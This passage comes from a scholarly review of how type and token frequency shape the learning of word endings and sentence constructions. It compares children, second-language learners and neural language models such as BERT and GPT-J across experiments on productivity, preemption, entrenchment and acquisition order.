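A more serious objection is that the formula depends only on how many exceptions there are, while the time a rule saves also depends on how frequent they are. Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, tested different orders of regular and irregular words and found that the same number of exceptions could favor a rule or not. A simple case makes the problem clear. If seven of ten verbs are exceptions and the three regular verbs are the rarest, a rule leaves the exceptions where they were in the list, and the regular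 verbs take seven steps each instead of eight, nine and ten. The rule saves time, although the principle allows only four exceptions. (The paper's own calculation differs about which orders favor a rule, because it weights regular verbs by their number rather than by how often people use them.)

Yang acknowledges the reverse problem in the artificial language where five nouns took "ka". Those five were the most frequent, so memorizing all nine plurals would have been faster than using a rule, but the children adopted the rule anyway. The infants heard every sentence equally often, which also violates the assumption that frequencies follow Zipf's law. Yang writes that "an idealized model of the reality does better than reality itself". The threshold may therefore describe what children do, but these results are evidence against the explanation that they do it to save search time.

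Ma and colleagues also examined transcripts of eight English-learning children up to the first recorded over-regularization, by which point a child must already have the -ed rule. Only Peter was within the limit, with 67 irregular verbs out of 424 and a limit of 70. Eve had 36 irregular verbs out of 93, over her limit of 20. The transcripts are a weak test because they capture only part of a child's vocabulary. They are most likely to miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular, so they exaggerate the share of irregular verbs.

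### Productivity as a matter of degree

Usage-based researchers generally hold that a pattern's productivity rises gradually with its type frequency and with the variety of words that follow it. In one kind of account, speakers compare a new word with stored words and tend to treat it like the most similar ones. Each stored word counts toward the pattern it follows, and more similar words count for more. This explains why English speakers often accept "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", which sounds like "sing", "ring" and "sink", although far more verbs take -ed.

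German plurals are hard to explain by simply counting types. Of the 458 common nouns that Yang took from speech to children, only 13 form the plural with -s, yet speakers extend -s to new words. Even the most common ending, -(e)n, has 286 exceptions, far above the limit of about 75 for a rule covering the whole set. Yang proposes that children who fail to find a general rule split the nouns by gender and by the sound of the last syllable, then look for rules within each group. The other endings account for nearly all nouns in this way, leaving -s as the default for the rest. Kapatsinski describes a different solution, in which -s is the default only for nouns that end in a full vowel, where it is common.

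Both solutions depend on choosing the right groups, and a free choice of groups could make almost any theory fit the data. Yang therefore requires independent evidence that children already know the distinction that defines the groups. There is some evidence for German, where children mark gender correctly about 80% of the time even before the age of three and master gender before plurals. Yang (2023) also stresses that the principle concerns how frequency interacts with the rest of grammar, and that type frequency is never the only factor.

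Researchers on the gradual side disagree about whether token frequency makes a pattern more productive, less productive or neither. *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology* reports three experiments in which adults learned artificial plurals faster and generalized them more when either type frequency or token frequency was higher. These results are closer to those of the adults than those of the children in Schuler and colleagues' experiment, so age may explain part of the disagreement. Elsner and Smith combined an experiment on people with simulations of neural networks, and they suggest that type frequency may only be a proxy for token frequency. The two usually rise together in natural language, so separating their effects requires an experiment that varies them independently.

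### Neural networks and the past tense

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. They started with ten very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network learned the first ten, began to over-regularize some of them after the others were added, and then recovered, as children do. It also produced sensible past tenses for verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that behavior can look rule-governed even when it comes from "a mechanism in which there is no explicit representation of the rule".

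In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the network started to over-regularize because its input suddenly filled with regular verbs, which does not happen to children. It also made errors that no child makes, such as "membled" for "mailed". Because its only input was the sound of a verb, it could not distinguish "ring" (past tense "rang") from "wring" (past tense "wrung"). Pinker and others later developed a dual-mechanism account, on which people produce regular forms by rule and retrieve irregular ones from an associative memory. On that account, token frequency should matter for "blew" but not for "jumped".

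The dispute revived when engineers built much better networks, which appeared to succeed at producing inflected forms (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*). In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network avoided many of the faults Pinker and Prince had identified. It learned almost all of its training verbs, and its preferences for the past tenses of invented verbs correlated with people's.

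Maria Corkery and two colleagues replied in 2019 by training the same kind of network many times from different random starting weights. The correlation between the network's output and people's judgments varied widely between runs. Even when they treated each run as one participant and pooled the results, the network fitted people's choices worse than an older program that learns explicit rules. So a network could learn the English past tense, but no one had shown that it extended the pattern to new verbs as people do.

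Few researchers now doubt that networks can be productive. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points to networks that can handle sequences longer than any in their training data, and adds that people also fail on some very long sentences. More recent tests mostly examine whether networks extend patterns to the same new words as people do, and whether they rely on type or token frequency.

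### Types and tokens in language models

Friedman and colleagues tested whether a small language model has a threshold like the infants'. They trained separate copies of BabyBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words, from scratch on sentences of random made-up words. Each sentence contained three words followed by the same three in a different order. In most sentences the first two words swapped places, and in the exceptions the last two did. The researchers then used new words to test whether each copy had a lower surprisal for the main pattern than for a pattern absent from its training sentences.

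Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, with no significant drop at Yang's limit. Repetition also mattered. Ten passes through 4,000 sentences produced about the same performance as four passes through 10,000, an equal number of tokens. After four passes through 4,000 sentences, models could not learn the rule even without exceptions, whereas infants the same age as those in the threshold experiment have learned such a rule from eight sentences repeated four times. But the infants had more than a year of experience with language and the models started with none, so the difference in the number of examples is less informative than the absence of a threshold.

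Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, studied how GPT-J, a larger open model, turns adjectives into nouns. English does this with -ity ("availability") or -ness ("selfishness"). Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, but those in -ive and -ous vary. They invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", and checked that none occurred in GPT-J's training text. They then compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns.

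To find out how GPT-J chose suffixes, researchers compared it with two simpler programs that learned from the same text. One infers rules, such as "adjectives in -tive take -ity". The other stores examples and chooses the suffix favored by those most similar to the new word. Each program had one version that counted every word once (types) and another that counted every occurrence (tokens).

The analogy program's noun for the made-up adjective "pepulative" depends on whether it counts types or tokens. Among stored adjectives in -lative, 88 take -ity and 27 take -ness, so counting types gives "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so counting tokens gives "pepulativeness", which is also GPT-J's choice.

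All the programs made the same predictions for -able and -ish, so those adjectives could not distinguish them. For -ive and -ous, the analogy program that counted tokens matched GPT-J best, on 69% of the -ive adjectives and 70% of the -ous adjectives, compared with 66% for the better rule program on each ending. Its advantage over both rule programs was statistically significant only for -ous, so this part of the evidence for analogy is modest.

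Hofmann and colleagues found further evidence in real words. GPT-J's preference for the correct noun over a form that never occurred was stronger for nouns with more than 100 occurrences in training than for those with ten or fewer. This held for every ending they tested, including the most regular. If GPT-J built regular nouns such as "selfishness" by rule, their frequency should make no difference. The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular forms, which speakers have no need to do under the dual-mechanism account. It is weaker evidence that GPT-J has no rules, since a network could store a noun and also be able to build it by rule.

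Twenty-two English speakers also chose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The table gives the share of adjectives for which each program or model chose the same noun as most of the speakers. Guessing would give about 50%.

| | -able | -ish | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy, counting types | 100% | 100% | 76% | 64% |
| Rules, counting types | 100% | 100% | 72% | 56% |
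| Analogy, counting tokens | 100% | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Rules, counting tokens | 100% | 100% | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-J | 89% | 99.7% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 100% | 44% | 40% |

People's choices fitted the programs that counted types better than those that counted tokens, and GPT-4 agreed with people less on the variable endings than the smaller, older GPT-J did. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalize over types and language models over tokens. With only 50 adjectives per ending, a gap of six points between two programs could easily be chance, but the language models trailed the best program by more than that. The volunteers were also highly educated, while much of GPT-J's training text came from the web, so people and model may have learned from different kinds of English. GPT-4 was no longer a leading model by 2026, and these results do not show whether its successors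 have the same weakness.

The researchers found a similar contrast between people and GPT-J with rare words. People rate a rare word like "precancellation" as more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognize its parts. Across 2,835 rare words, people found those with recognizable parts more familiar on average than those without, while GPT-J gave the words with recognizable parts slightly lower probabilities. A probability is not a rating of familiarity, but one would expect this result if the model's predictions follow the frequency of each whole word.

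Models tested in other languages also depend heavily on the amount of training data. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gave models a wug test in several languages, with 30 words made by changing the first consonant of real ones. Their accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. Languages with more speakers usually have more text, but more text contains both more types and more tokens, so we can't tell from this result which of them helped.

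*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared five transformers with 107 Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs. Some Spanish verbs, such as "poner" ("to put"), have one stem in "pongo" ("I put") and the subjunctive "ponga", and another in "pones" ("you put"). For each invented verb, the speakers saw two forms with different stems, such as "bus-" and "but-", and had to produce a third. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, and their accuracy depended on how common it was in training, but none extended it to the invented verbs as the speakers did.

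Language models that store a great many individual words can nevertheless also represent properties that those words share. The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the first sound of the next word, and *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that this property lies along a single direction in the space of a model's embeddings. A model could use that direction to choose the right article for a word that was not in its training data, without comparing the word with similar ones, but finding the direction does not prove that the model uses it.

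## Frequency and the learning of sentence constructions

Speakers extend sentence patterns as well as word patterns like the plural in "wugs". Once phones made texting possible, people who already said "send me the address" could easily say "text me the address". The pattern, a verb followed by a recipient and a thing, is a construction that means roughly that somebody transfers something to somebody. Children's learning could be affected by how often they hear a particular string of words, how often they hear a particular verb in a construction, and how many different verbs they hear in it.

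### Strings of several words

Bannard and Matthews, in *Stored Word Sequences in Language Learning*, ran the experiment on four-word strings that Ambridge and colleagues cite in their review. They searched 1.72 million words that one English mother said to her son when he was between two and five, and chose 13 pairs of strings that differed only in the last word. The mother said "a lot of noise" about 106 times and "a lot of juice" twice, but she used "noise" about as often as "juice" and "of noise" about as often as "of juice". Both strings in a pair used the same recording of the first three words, so differences in how clearly the speaker pronounced them could not make one string easier to repeat.

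Two-year-olds repeated 42% of the frequent strings and 32% of the rare ones without error, and three-year-olds repeated 69% and 65%. The three-year-olds also said the first three words about 4% faster when the frequent ending followed. The advantage in accuracy was reliable across children but only marginal across the 13 pairs (p = 0.07). Because "lot of noise" is also more common than "lot of juice", the children may have stored three-word strings rather than four-word ones, but in either case they had stored strings longer than two words.

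Stored strings could also help children with questions, where English changes the order of words and children often make errors such as "What he can do?" A child who has stored "how do" as the start of a question already has the right word order. *Explaining errors in children's questions* (Rowland, 2007) analyzed the questions of ten children aged two to five. The children made fewer errors in the types of question they often heard, and neither the choice of question word or auxiliary verb nor the frequency of the single words could explain this. In an earlier study, a boy called Adam got questions with "where shall" right and questions with "what shall" wrong.

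The same strings can also lead to errors. *Predicting children's errors with negative questions* (2009) reports an experiment in which 50 three- and four-year-olds asked questions with "can" and "does". Only children who could correctly ask "What does she want?" produced errors like "What does she doesn't want?", apparently by joining a stored opening ("What does") to a statement ("she doesn't want"). How often children hear an opening correlated with correct use for 11 of the 12 openings tested, but children made more errors on some negative questions than the questions' frequency predicted.

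Nativists can accept these findings and still keep rules. Ambridge and colleagues describe a proposal in which children learn rules for moving words around, but each rule covers a narrow set of cases, and children learn the rules for common cases first. Children who learned this way would also make fewer errors with common questions.

Children also hold more firmly to a verb's usual word order when they have heard the verb often. In weird-word-order studies, an adult describes scenes in an order that English does not allow. Children tend to copy the odd order when the verb is new ("Elmo the car gopping") or rare ("Fox bear rammed"), but when they have often heard the verb, they correct the order and say "Fox pushed bear". Usage-based researchers infer from this that young children's knowledge of word order is tied to particular verbs, since a child with one rule for all verbs should correct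 every verb alike. But a child with a general rule might still trust an adult about an unfamiliar verb. The studies are therefore better evidence that children's confidence in a verb's word order grows with the verb's frequency than that young children lack a general rule.

Some of the frequencies that matter are more abstract. Children understood "I'm blicking Teddy the frog" better than "I'm blicking the Teddy the frog". In 94% of such sentences in child-directed speech, the recipient is a proper name, so the children had apparently learned what kind of phrase to expect there. (Two phrases in a row beginning with "the" are also confusing in themselves.)

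### When one verb dominates

Many constructions occur with one verb much more often than with any other, as the pattern in "give me the book" does with "give". The linguists Devin Casenhiser and Adele Goldberg asked whether such an imbalance helps children learn what a construction means. Suppose a child hears a new construction 16 times with five different verbs. In a balanced set, the verbs might occur four, three, three, three and three times. In a skewed set, one verb might occur eight times and the others twice each. The type frequency is 5 in both sets, so any difference in learning must come from how the tokens are divided among the verbs.

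Several experiments by Casenhiser, Goldberg and others found that children learned a construction's meaning better from skewed sets of examples, in which one verb dominates, than from balanced sets. One explanation is that the dominant verb gives learners a steady example to compare the others with. But Ambridge and colleagues also cite one experiment that found no difference between the two kinds of set and another that found the balanced set better. The effect may depend on the learners or the construction, and these conflicting results are a reason not to treat skewed input as a general aid to learning.

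### Learning what not to say

A speaker who has heard "told me the answer" and "gave me the answer" might say "explained me the answer". English speakers reject that wording, though most were never told it was wrong. Never having heard it doesn't fully explain why, because they accept countless other sentences they have never heard. Linguists call this the problem of negative evidence.

Children do go too far at first. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* lists "uncome", "unhate" and "uncapture" among the errors of children as young as three, and argues that negative evidence, such as correction, cannot fully explain why the errors stop. On Yang's Tolerance Principle, a pattern with too many exceptions would not become productive in the first place. Two other proposals concern how often the child hears the verb:

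- **Entrenchment:** the more often a learner has heard a verb in any sentence, the worse the verb sounds in a construction in which the learner has never heard it.
- **Preemption:** the verb sounds worse only the more often the learner has heard it in a rival construction with the same or nearly the same meaning.

The table applies both to a sentence that English speakers reject, "The clown laughed the man".

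| What the child hears | Counts against it under entrenchment | Counts against it under preemption |
|---|---|---|
| "The clown made the man laugh" | Yes | Yes |
| "The man laughed" | Yes | No |
| "Don't laugh" | Yes | No |

Likewise, "She explained the answer to me" counts against "She explained me the answer" on both proposals, but "She explained why" counts only under entrenchment. The predictions come apart for verbs that people use often but seldom in the rival construction. (A third proposal, which *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* describes alongside these two, appeals to meaning. "The joke giggled him" sounds wrong because the construction requires someone or something to act on him directly, and giggling does not work like that.)

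Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, used a case where preemption and entrenchment make different predictions. Both correctly predict that people find "vanish a rabbit" better than "disappear a rabbit". Entrenchment predicts this because "disappear" is the more common verb, and preemption because speakers have often heard "make it disappear". "Swim" is also far more common than "backstroke", so entrenchment predicts that "swim the children to shore" should sound worse than "backstroke the children to shore". Preemption predicts no difference, because English has no ready-made alternative to such a sentence. People accept the two sentences equally readily, as preemption predicts.

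### Made-up languages

In real languages, the verbs people use most also tend to occur most in any rival construction. Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, avoided this problem by inventing a language. They taught it to eighty English-speaking adults. Each sentence consisted of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" and "kem". The adults heard "chila" 64 times with "gos" and never with "kem", "tombat" 64 times with "kem", and "coomo" 32 times with each particle.

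All participants heard the same sentences equally often, but the particles' meanings differed between two groups. For one group, "gos" and "kem" both described someone doing something to an object, as in "he dropped the ball" and "he made the ball drop", so hearing "chila gos" repeatedly should preempt "chila kem". For the other group, "kem" meant that the object moved by itself ("the ball dropped"), so "chila gos" didn't express the same meaning as "chila kem", and only entrenchment could make "chila kem" sound wrong.

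Participants then rated "chila kem" and, for comparison, "panjol kem", whose verb was new to them. The group with rival particles rated "chila kem" as worse. The Bayes factor was 139, meaning the data were 139 times more probable if the effect existed than if it did not. In the other group it was 0.09, so the data were about 11 times more probable if there was no effect.

*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (2023) reports five studies of this design with adults and children, some using made-up nouns in place of verbs. All five found preemption but not entrenchment, and three gave positive evidence that entrenchment was absent. Because the experimenters set the frequencies, this is the best available evidence about cause. But a few dozen repetitions of "chila" in a short experiment are far fewer than the thousands of times a speaker has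 heard "laugh", and entrenchment may take longer to build up.

### Evidence for entrenchment

Studies of real verbs have often found the opposite. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, people aged 5 to 6, 9 to 10 and 18 to 22 rated errors such as "Daddy giggled the baby". The verb's total frequency predicted how bad the error sounded, at least for the adults and the older children, but its frequency in the closest rival construction did not.

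Words with "un-" make it easier to separate entrenchment from preemption, because the rival is often a word unrelated in form. Entrenchment would make "unclose" sound wrong because people have heard "close" so often, while preemption would do so because they have heard "open" where "unclose" could have been used. Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations*, had 36 children and 18 adults rate the "un-" forms of 48 verbs, and found that the frequencies of both the verb and its rivals affected the ratings.

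*Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization* (Ambridge, Barak and colleagues, 2018) then reanalyzed earlier experiments with better measures. For errors in sentence constructions, preemption and entrenchment each nearly always had an effect when tested alone, but the two frequencies were so closely correlated that the researchers could rarely separate the effects. They could separate them for "un-" words, where both effects were reliable and preemption apparently grew stronger with age. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure*, a later comparison of English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and the Mayan language K'iche', had the same difficulty.

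Both kinds of study therefore support preemption, but the evidence for entrenchment comes from correlations across real verbs, which could reflect something else about common verbs. The 2018 analysis suggests that both effects may emerge as learners try to express meanings, without a separate mechanism for either. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would produce preemption in this way, because each "made the man laugh" a learner hears would strengthen that way of expressing the event and weaken the others.

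### Verb agreement in language models

Researchers can choose everything that a language model trains on, whereas they cannot remove a kind of sentence from a child's life. In an early example, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) trained copies of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia and tested whether they made verbs agree with their subjects. For a sentence such as "The section adds nothing", the test hid the verb and compared the scores that BERT gave to "adds" and "add".

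On real sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 3.3% of the time if the subject and verb had occurred together in training, and 8.8% of the time if they never had. On grammatical nonsense, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", the error rates were 15.6% and 17.6%. Always choosing the more common form of the verb would give the wrong answer for 39% of the real sentences and half of the nonsense. BERT had therefore learned something more general than a list of subject-verb pairs.

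The relative frequency of a verb's forms still affected BERT's accuracy. "Combat", for example, occurs 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. On nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 62.5% when the wrong form of a verb was at least 16 times as common as the right one, and 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one.

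To find out whether frequency caused these errors, the researchers removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs, put back between one and 10,000 sentences for each form, and trained a new BERT for each number. Errors fell steadily as the number of examples increased. When they added examples of one form but kept the number for the competing form constant, errors on the competing form increased. Ambridge and colleagues describe the same two effects in children.

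The two effects seemed to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from BERT's internal representation of a verb whether the form was singular or plural. The classifier often failed on rare verbs, which accounts for many of BERT's errors on them. When a form was merely rarer than the verb's other form, the classifier did no worse, but BERT still chose the more common form even though its representation contained the information needed to choose correctly. BERT also needed between 10 and 100 examples of a form to represent its number, although one sentence like "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is plural. BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, so current models' error rates can't be inferred from its own.

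### Removing sentences from the training text

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained small transformers on about 100 million words, in which 2,448 such phrases appeared in 0.02% of the utterances. The test phrases were not in the training text, and people had rated them as clearly acceptable. A model passed an item only if it scored the phrase higher than all four altered versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

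The models passed 70% of items. When the researchers removed all the detected examples and retrained the models, they still passed 47%. The training text then contained neither "a beautiful five days" nor "a five beautiful days", yet the models tended to prefer the possible one. Yang points out that impossible sentences and rare ones are both missing from the input, but a model can have indirect evidence for the rare ones.

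The researchers also looked for that evidence by removing other things from the training text. Some common sentences treat a plural amount as one thing, as in "a few days" or "five miles is a long way". Without these, the models gave unseen phrases like "a beautiful five days" a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing the same amount of text at random did less harm. The models also did much worse when trained on text without a simpler pattern, that adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numbers do. But models that only counted strings of up to four words failed every item, so short strings alone cannot explain the result.

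When the researchers left some examples of the construction in the training data, models learned more from a set with varied adjectives and nouns than from an equally large set that repeated the same few. This fits the importance of type frequency for learning word endings. It does not settle the dispute about skewed input, because the varied set contained more different words, while the experiments with children kept the number of different verbs the same.

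*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the common choice between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, so "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" sounds much better than "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". Models trained on 88 million words learned this preference. The table gives the correlation between how much shorter the recipient is than the thing given and how strongly a model prefers to put the recipient first.

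| Sentences of this kind in the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| As people produced them | 0.43 |
| Each one in both orders | 0.33 |
| None | 0.24 |
| None, nor other verbs followed by two phrases | 0.22 |
| Each one in the opposite order only | −0.03 |

English speakers put short phrases first in many kinds of sentence, so a model with the same preference might have learned it from "gave" sentences or from the others. A correlation between the training text and the model's preferences could not have separated these influences. The drop from 0.43 to 0.24 means that the "gave" sentences contributed something, and the 0.24 that is left must come from elsewhere. Yao and colleagues then rearranged the phrases in the remaining text. Models trained on text with short phrases first kept the preference, while models trained on text with long phrases first lost it, and in one version it reversed.

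The search for sentences to delete can miss some. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of 4,000 sentences by hand and found one that had been missed. They estimated that about 2,250 remained in the whole text and added about as many in the opposite order to offset them. Misra and Mahowald made a similar check. A larger limitation is that the experiments show what a transformer can learn from text, and children may not learn the same things. Neither study tested a prohibition like the one on "explained me the answer", which is probably harder to learn than a preference between two acceptable orders.

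### From broad patterns to narrow ones

On usage-based accounts, children start with narrow patterns, such as who kicks what, and gradually combine them into general ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found the opposite order in transformers. They trained 100 very small transformers on an artificial language whose core sentences had one word from each of four classes, always in the same order. The classes contained groups of words that occurred only with matching groups, and some of these groups contained smaller ones with stricter limits.

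The models learned the four classes first. A tenth of the way through training, one model ranked all 40 words of the last class above every other word, but mixed the ten that could come next with 30 that had never appeared in that context. It ranked some combinations absent from its training text above others that were in it. Later the models narrowed their predictions, first to the groups and then to the smaller groups.

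This resembles the way a child says "uncome" and later stops. The models received no corrections beyond the actual next words. Preemption cannot explain the narrowing, because it requires hearing competing ways to say the same thing, and nothing in this language has a meaning. But the researchers generated every permitted sentence once, whereas children hear a few verbs far more than the rest. The models had no especially frequent verb like "give" to start from, so the experiment does not show that children also begin with broad patterns. The networks were also very small, with four numbers to represent each word, which may have favored coarse distinctions.

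Preemption requires a learner to treat a whole construction as a unit with a meaning. A model trained on text can learn that meaning only from context. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, tested whether a model can track the contexts of a pattern separately from the contexts of its words. Their artificial language had two three-word patterns, BAA and ABA, made from the same two classes of words. Words of a third class, M, went with BAA, and words of a fourth, N, went with ABA. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so a model that only counted which words occur together, ignoring their order, could not distinguish M from N.

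The models learned the difference, and on average, 100 separately trained models could use it to complete combinations that were not in their training text. They began to learn the patterns somewhat earlier than the contexts. When the researchers replaced every BAA with ABA, so that M and N went with the same pattern, a model could not tell M from N even after 15 times as much training. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can attach information to a construction as a whole. In English, the contexts of "gave Mary a book" and "gave a book to Mary" differ too, since the recipient in the first is usually someone already mentioned. But that difference is far less regular, and the study did not test whether models learn it from ordinary text.

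## Frequency in second-language learning

Adults who start a second language already have words for most of what they want to say, which gives them an advantage with vocabulary. They also have long-standing habits about which parts of a sentence to attend to, which can make them overlook things a child would learn.

Earlier knowledge can also compete directly with new knowledge. Ellis (2006), in *Selective Attention and Transfer Phenomena in L2 Acquisition*, describes an American who had lived for long periods in Britain, where "jelly" means a gelatin dessert. When a host in Edinburgh asked for some jelly from the cupboard, the American sent her daughter for a jar of jam. Years of hearing the British meaning had not displaced the one she learned first.

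Ellis argued in a 2002 review of frequency effects that people's processing of language reflects the frequencies in their input at every level, from sounds and spelling to grammar. In one experiment the review describes, English speakers judged how much made-up words resembled English ones. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with how common the words' sound sequences are in English. Ellis suggested that second-language learners, too, typically move from fixed phrases through narrow patterns to general constructions.

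Gass and Mackey (2002), in *Frequency effects and second language acquisition*, replied that frequency matters in several areas, including conversation and speech processing, but is only part of the explanation. Learners seem to acquire some parts of a language in their own order and at their own pace, however frequent the input is. They also have no trouble acquiring some forms that they rarely meet. Research on vocabulary mostly supports Ellis's claim, but the acquisition of some English grammatical endings is hard to reconcile with a simple version of it.

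### Meeting a new word again

Researchers call vocabulary learning incidental when people pick up words while reading or listening for the content, without expecting a vocabulary test. *The Effects of Repetition on Incidental Vocabulary Learning* (Uchihara, Webb and Yanagisawa, 2019) combines 26 studies of second-language learners and reports an average correlation of 0.34 between how often learners met a word and how well they learned it. The number of encounters therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in learning.

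The correlation between repetition and word learning varied widely across studies. Older learners benefited more from repetition than younger ones, and the effect was larger in experiments with made-up words. Learners may already partly know some real words, which would make it harder to measure the effect of the encounters in the study.

*How effective is second language incidental vocabulary learning?* (Webb, Uchihara and Yanagisawa, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 24 experiments, with 2,771 learners, that measured how many new words learners pick up incidentally. Each experiment had a control group that took the same tests without meeting the words, because taking a test twice can itself raise scores. On average, learners knew 9 to 18% of the new words immediately afterward and 6 to 17% on later tests. On the immediate tests, reading and listening gave similar results (17% and 15%), while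 watching videos gave only 7%.

These percentages depend on the type of test. Choosing a word's meaning from a list is easier than recalling it, so a learner may choose the right meaning but be unable to recall it. Spacing out the encounters also helps, as it did for Schwartz and Terrell's toddlers.

Learners benefited from as few as two exposures in an experiment that presented foreign words to several senses at once, and the first few exposures helped most. Ellis (2022), in *Second language learning of morphology*, argues that the first encounter also has a different function from later ones. When people first heard "COVID-19" on the news, for example, they consciously linked its sound to an illness and to pictures of a spiked virus. With later encounters, they unconsciously adjusted their sense of how common the word was and which words tended to accompany it.

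In *A Meta-Analysis and Meta-Regression of Incidental Second Language Word Learning*, De Vos, Schriefers and Lemhöfer combined 32 studies of incidental word learning from speech and found that adults learned more words than children did. This advantage does not extend to grammatical endings.

### Frequent endings that learners acquire late

English learners hear the -s of "she walks" many times a day, yet Ellis cites a study in which children learning English as a second language took five years or more to go from never using it to using it in 80% of the places that require it. Another study followed Wes, a fluent adult learner who picked up English without formal teaching. Over five years, he did not reach 90% accuracy on any of the grammatical elements the researcher counted, except those he had already mastered.

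A European project followed 40 adults as they learned the language of the country they lived in. All of them went through a stage of using nouns, verbs and adverbs with no endings, and about a third stayed at that stage, although they continued to learn words. Learners of English also have lasting trouble with the articles "the" and "a", even though these are among the most frequent words in the language.

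One reason is that endings and function words have low salience: they are short and unstressed, so they are hard to notice. When researchers cut words like "by" and "for" out of recorded speech and played them against background noise, native speakers recognized only 40 to 50% of them, compared with 90 to 100% of similar-sounding content words such as "buy" and "four". Fluent listeners can fill in what they miss from the rest of the sentence, but beginners don't know enough of the language to do so.

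Frequency contributes to this problem. Speakers tend to shorten the forms they use most, so common words and endings lose sounds over generations. These forms also become more ambiguous, because some that once sounded different come to sound alike. English -s can mark a plural ("kids"), a possessive ("Tanner's guitar") or a verb ("Aspen thinks"), and it can be short for "is".

Ambiguity lowers a form's contingency, which is how reliably the form signals a particular meaning. Psychologists measure contingency with ΔP ("delta P"), the probability of the meaning when the form is present minus its probability when the form is absent. Suppose a learner hears 1,000 words, 100 of which end in -s. The invented counts below are for -s as a signal that a word is plural.

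| | Plural | Not plural |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in -s | a = 60 | b = 40 |
| Does not end in -s | c = 10 ("feet", "children") | d = 890 |

The formula is:

> ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Here, ΔP is 60/100 − 10/900, or about 0.59. ΔP is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for a useless one. If 20 of the 100 words ending in -s are verbs like "walks", and no verbs of this kind lack the ending, then -s as a signal of such a verb has a ΔP of 20/100 − 0/900, or only 0.2. Hearing twice as much of the same kind of English would double all four counts and leave ΔP unchanged.

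Ellis illustrates the difference between frequency and contingency with birds. People see birds' eyes as often as their wings, but only the wings help to tell birds from other animals, because few other animals have them.

Many endings are also redundant. In "yesterday I walked", "yesterday" already places the event in the past, and in "three kids", "three" already shows that there is more than one. Learners can understand both phrases without the endings, so they gain little by noticing them, and people usually understand learners who leave them out.

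### Predicting the order of grammatical elements

Learners of English as a second language tend to acquire its grammatical elements in a similar order. Plural -s and the -ing of "going" come early, articles come later, and the -s of verbs and possessives comes near the end. *Explaining the "Natural Order of L2 Morpheme Acquisition" in English* (Goldschneider and DeKeyser, 2001) tested five possible explanations for this order on data from 12 studies of 924 learners' speech.

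They scored salience by the number of sounds in an element, whether it contains a vowel, and how resonant its sounds are. Salience had the strongest correlation with acquisition order (0.63), followed by frequency (0.44) and regularity of form (0.41). Elements are less regular if they have several pronunciations, like the -s in "cats", "dogs" and "horses", or if they sound like other elements. These three factors, together with an element's grammatical category and the complexity of its meaning, explained 71% of the variation in acquisition order.

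Frequency therefore helps to predict the order, but less well than how easy an element is to hear (its salience). The study covered only six elements, which makes overlapping factors hard to separate. Salience also cannot explain the whole order, because plural, possessive and verbal -s sound the same, yet learners usually acquire the plural well before the other two.

The order of acquisition also depends on the learner's first language. Ellis cites an analysis of about 10,000 exam scripts by speakers of seven languages, in which first language affected both accuracy and order. The effect was strongest for elements that express a distinction found only in some languages.

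### Why knowing one signal can hide another

Salience, contingency and redundancy apply to children too, so they do not explain why adults have more difficulty with endings. Ellis attributes this to adults already knowing other signals for the same meanings. In animals and people, learning that one signal predicts an event makes it harder to learn that a second signal occurring alongside it also predicts the event, an effect psychologists call blocking.

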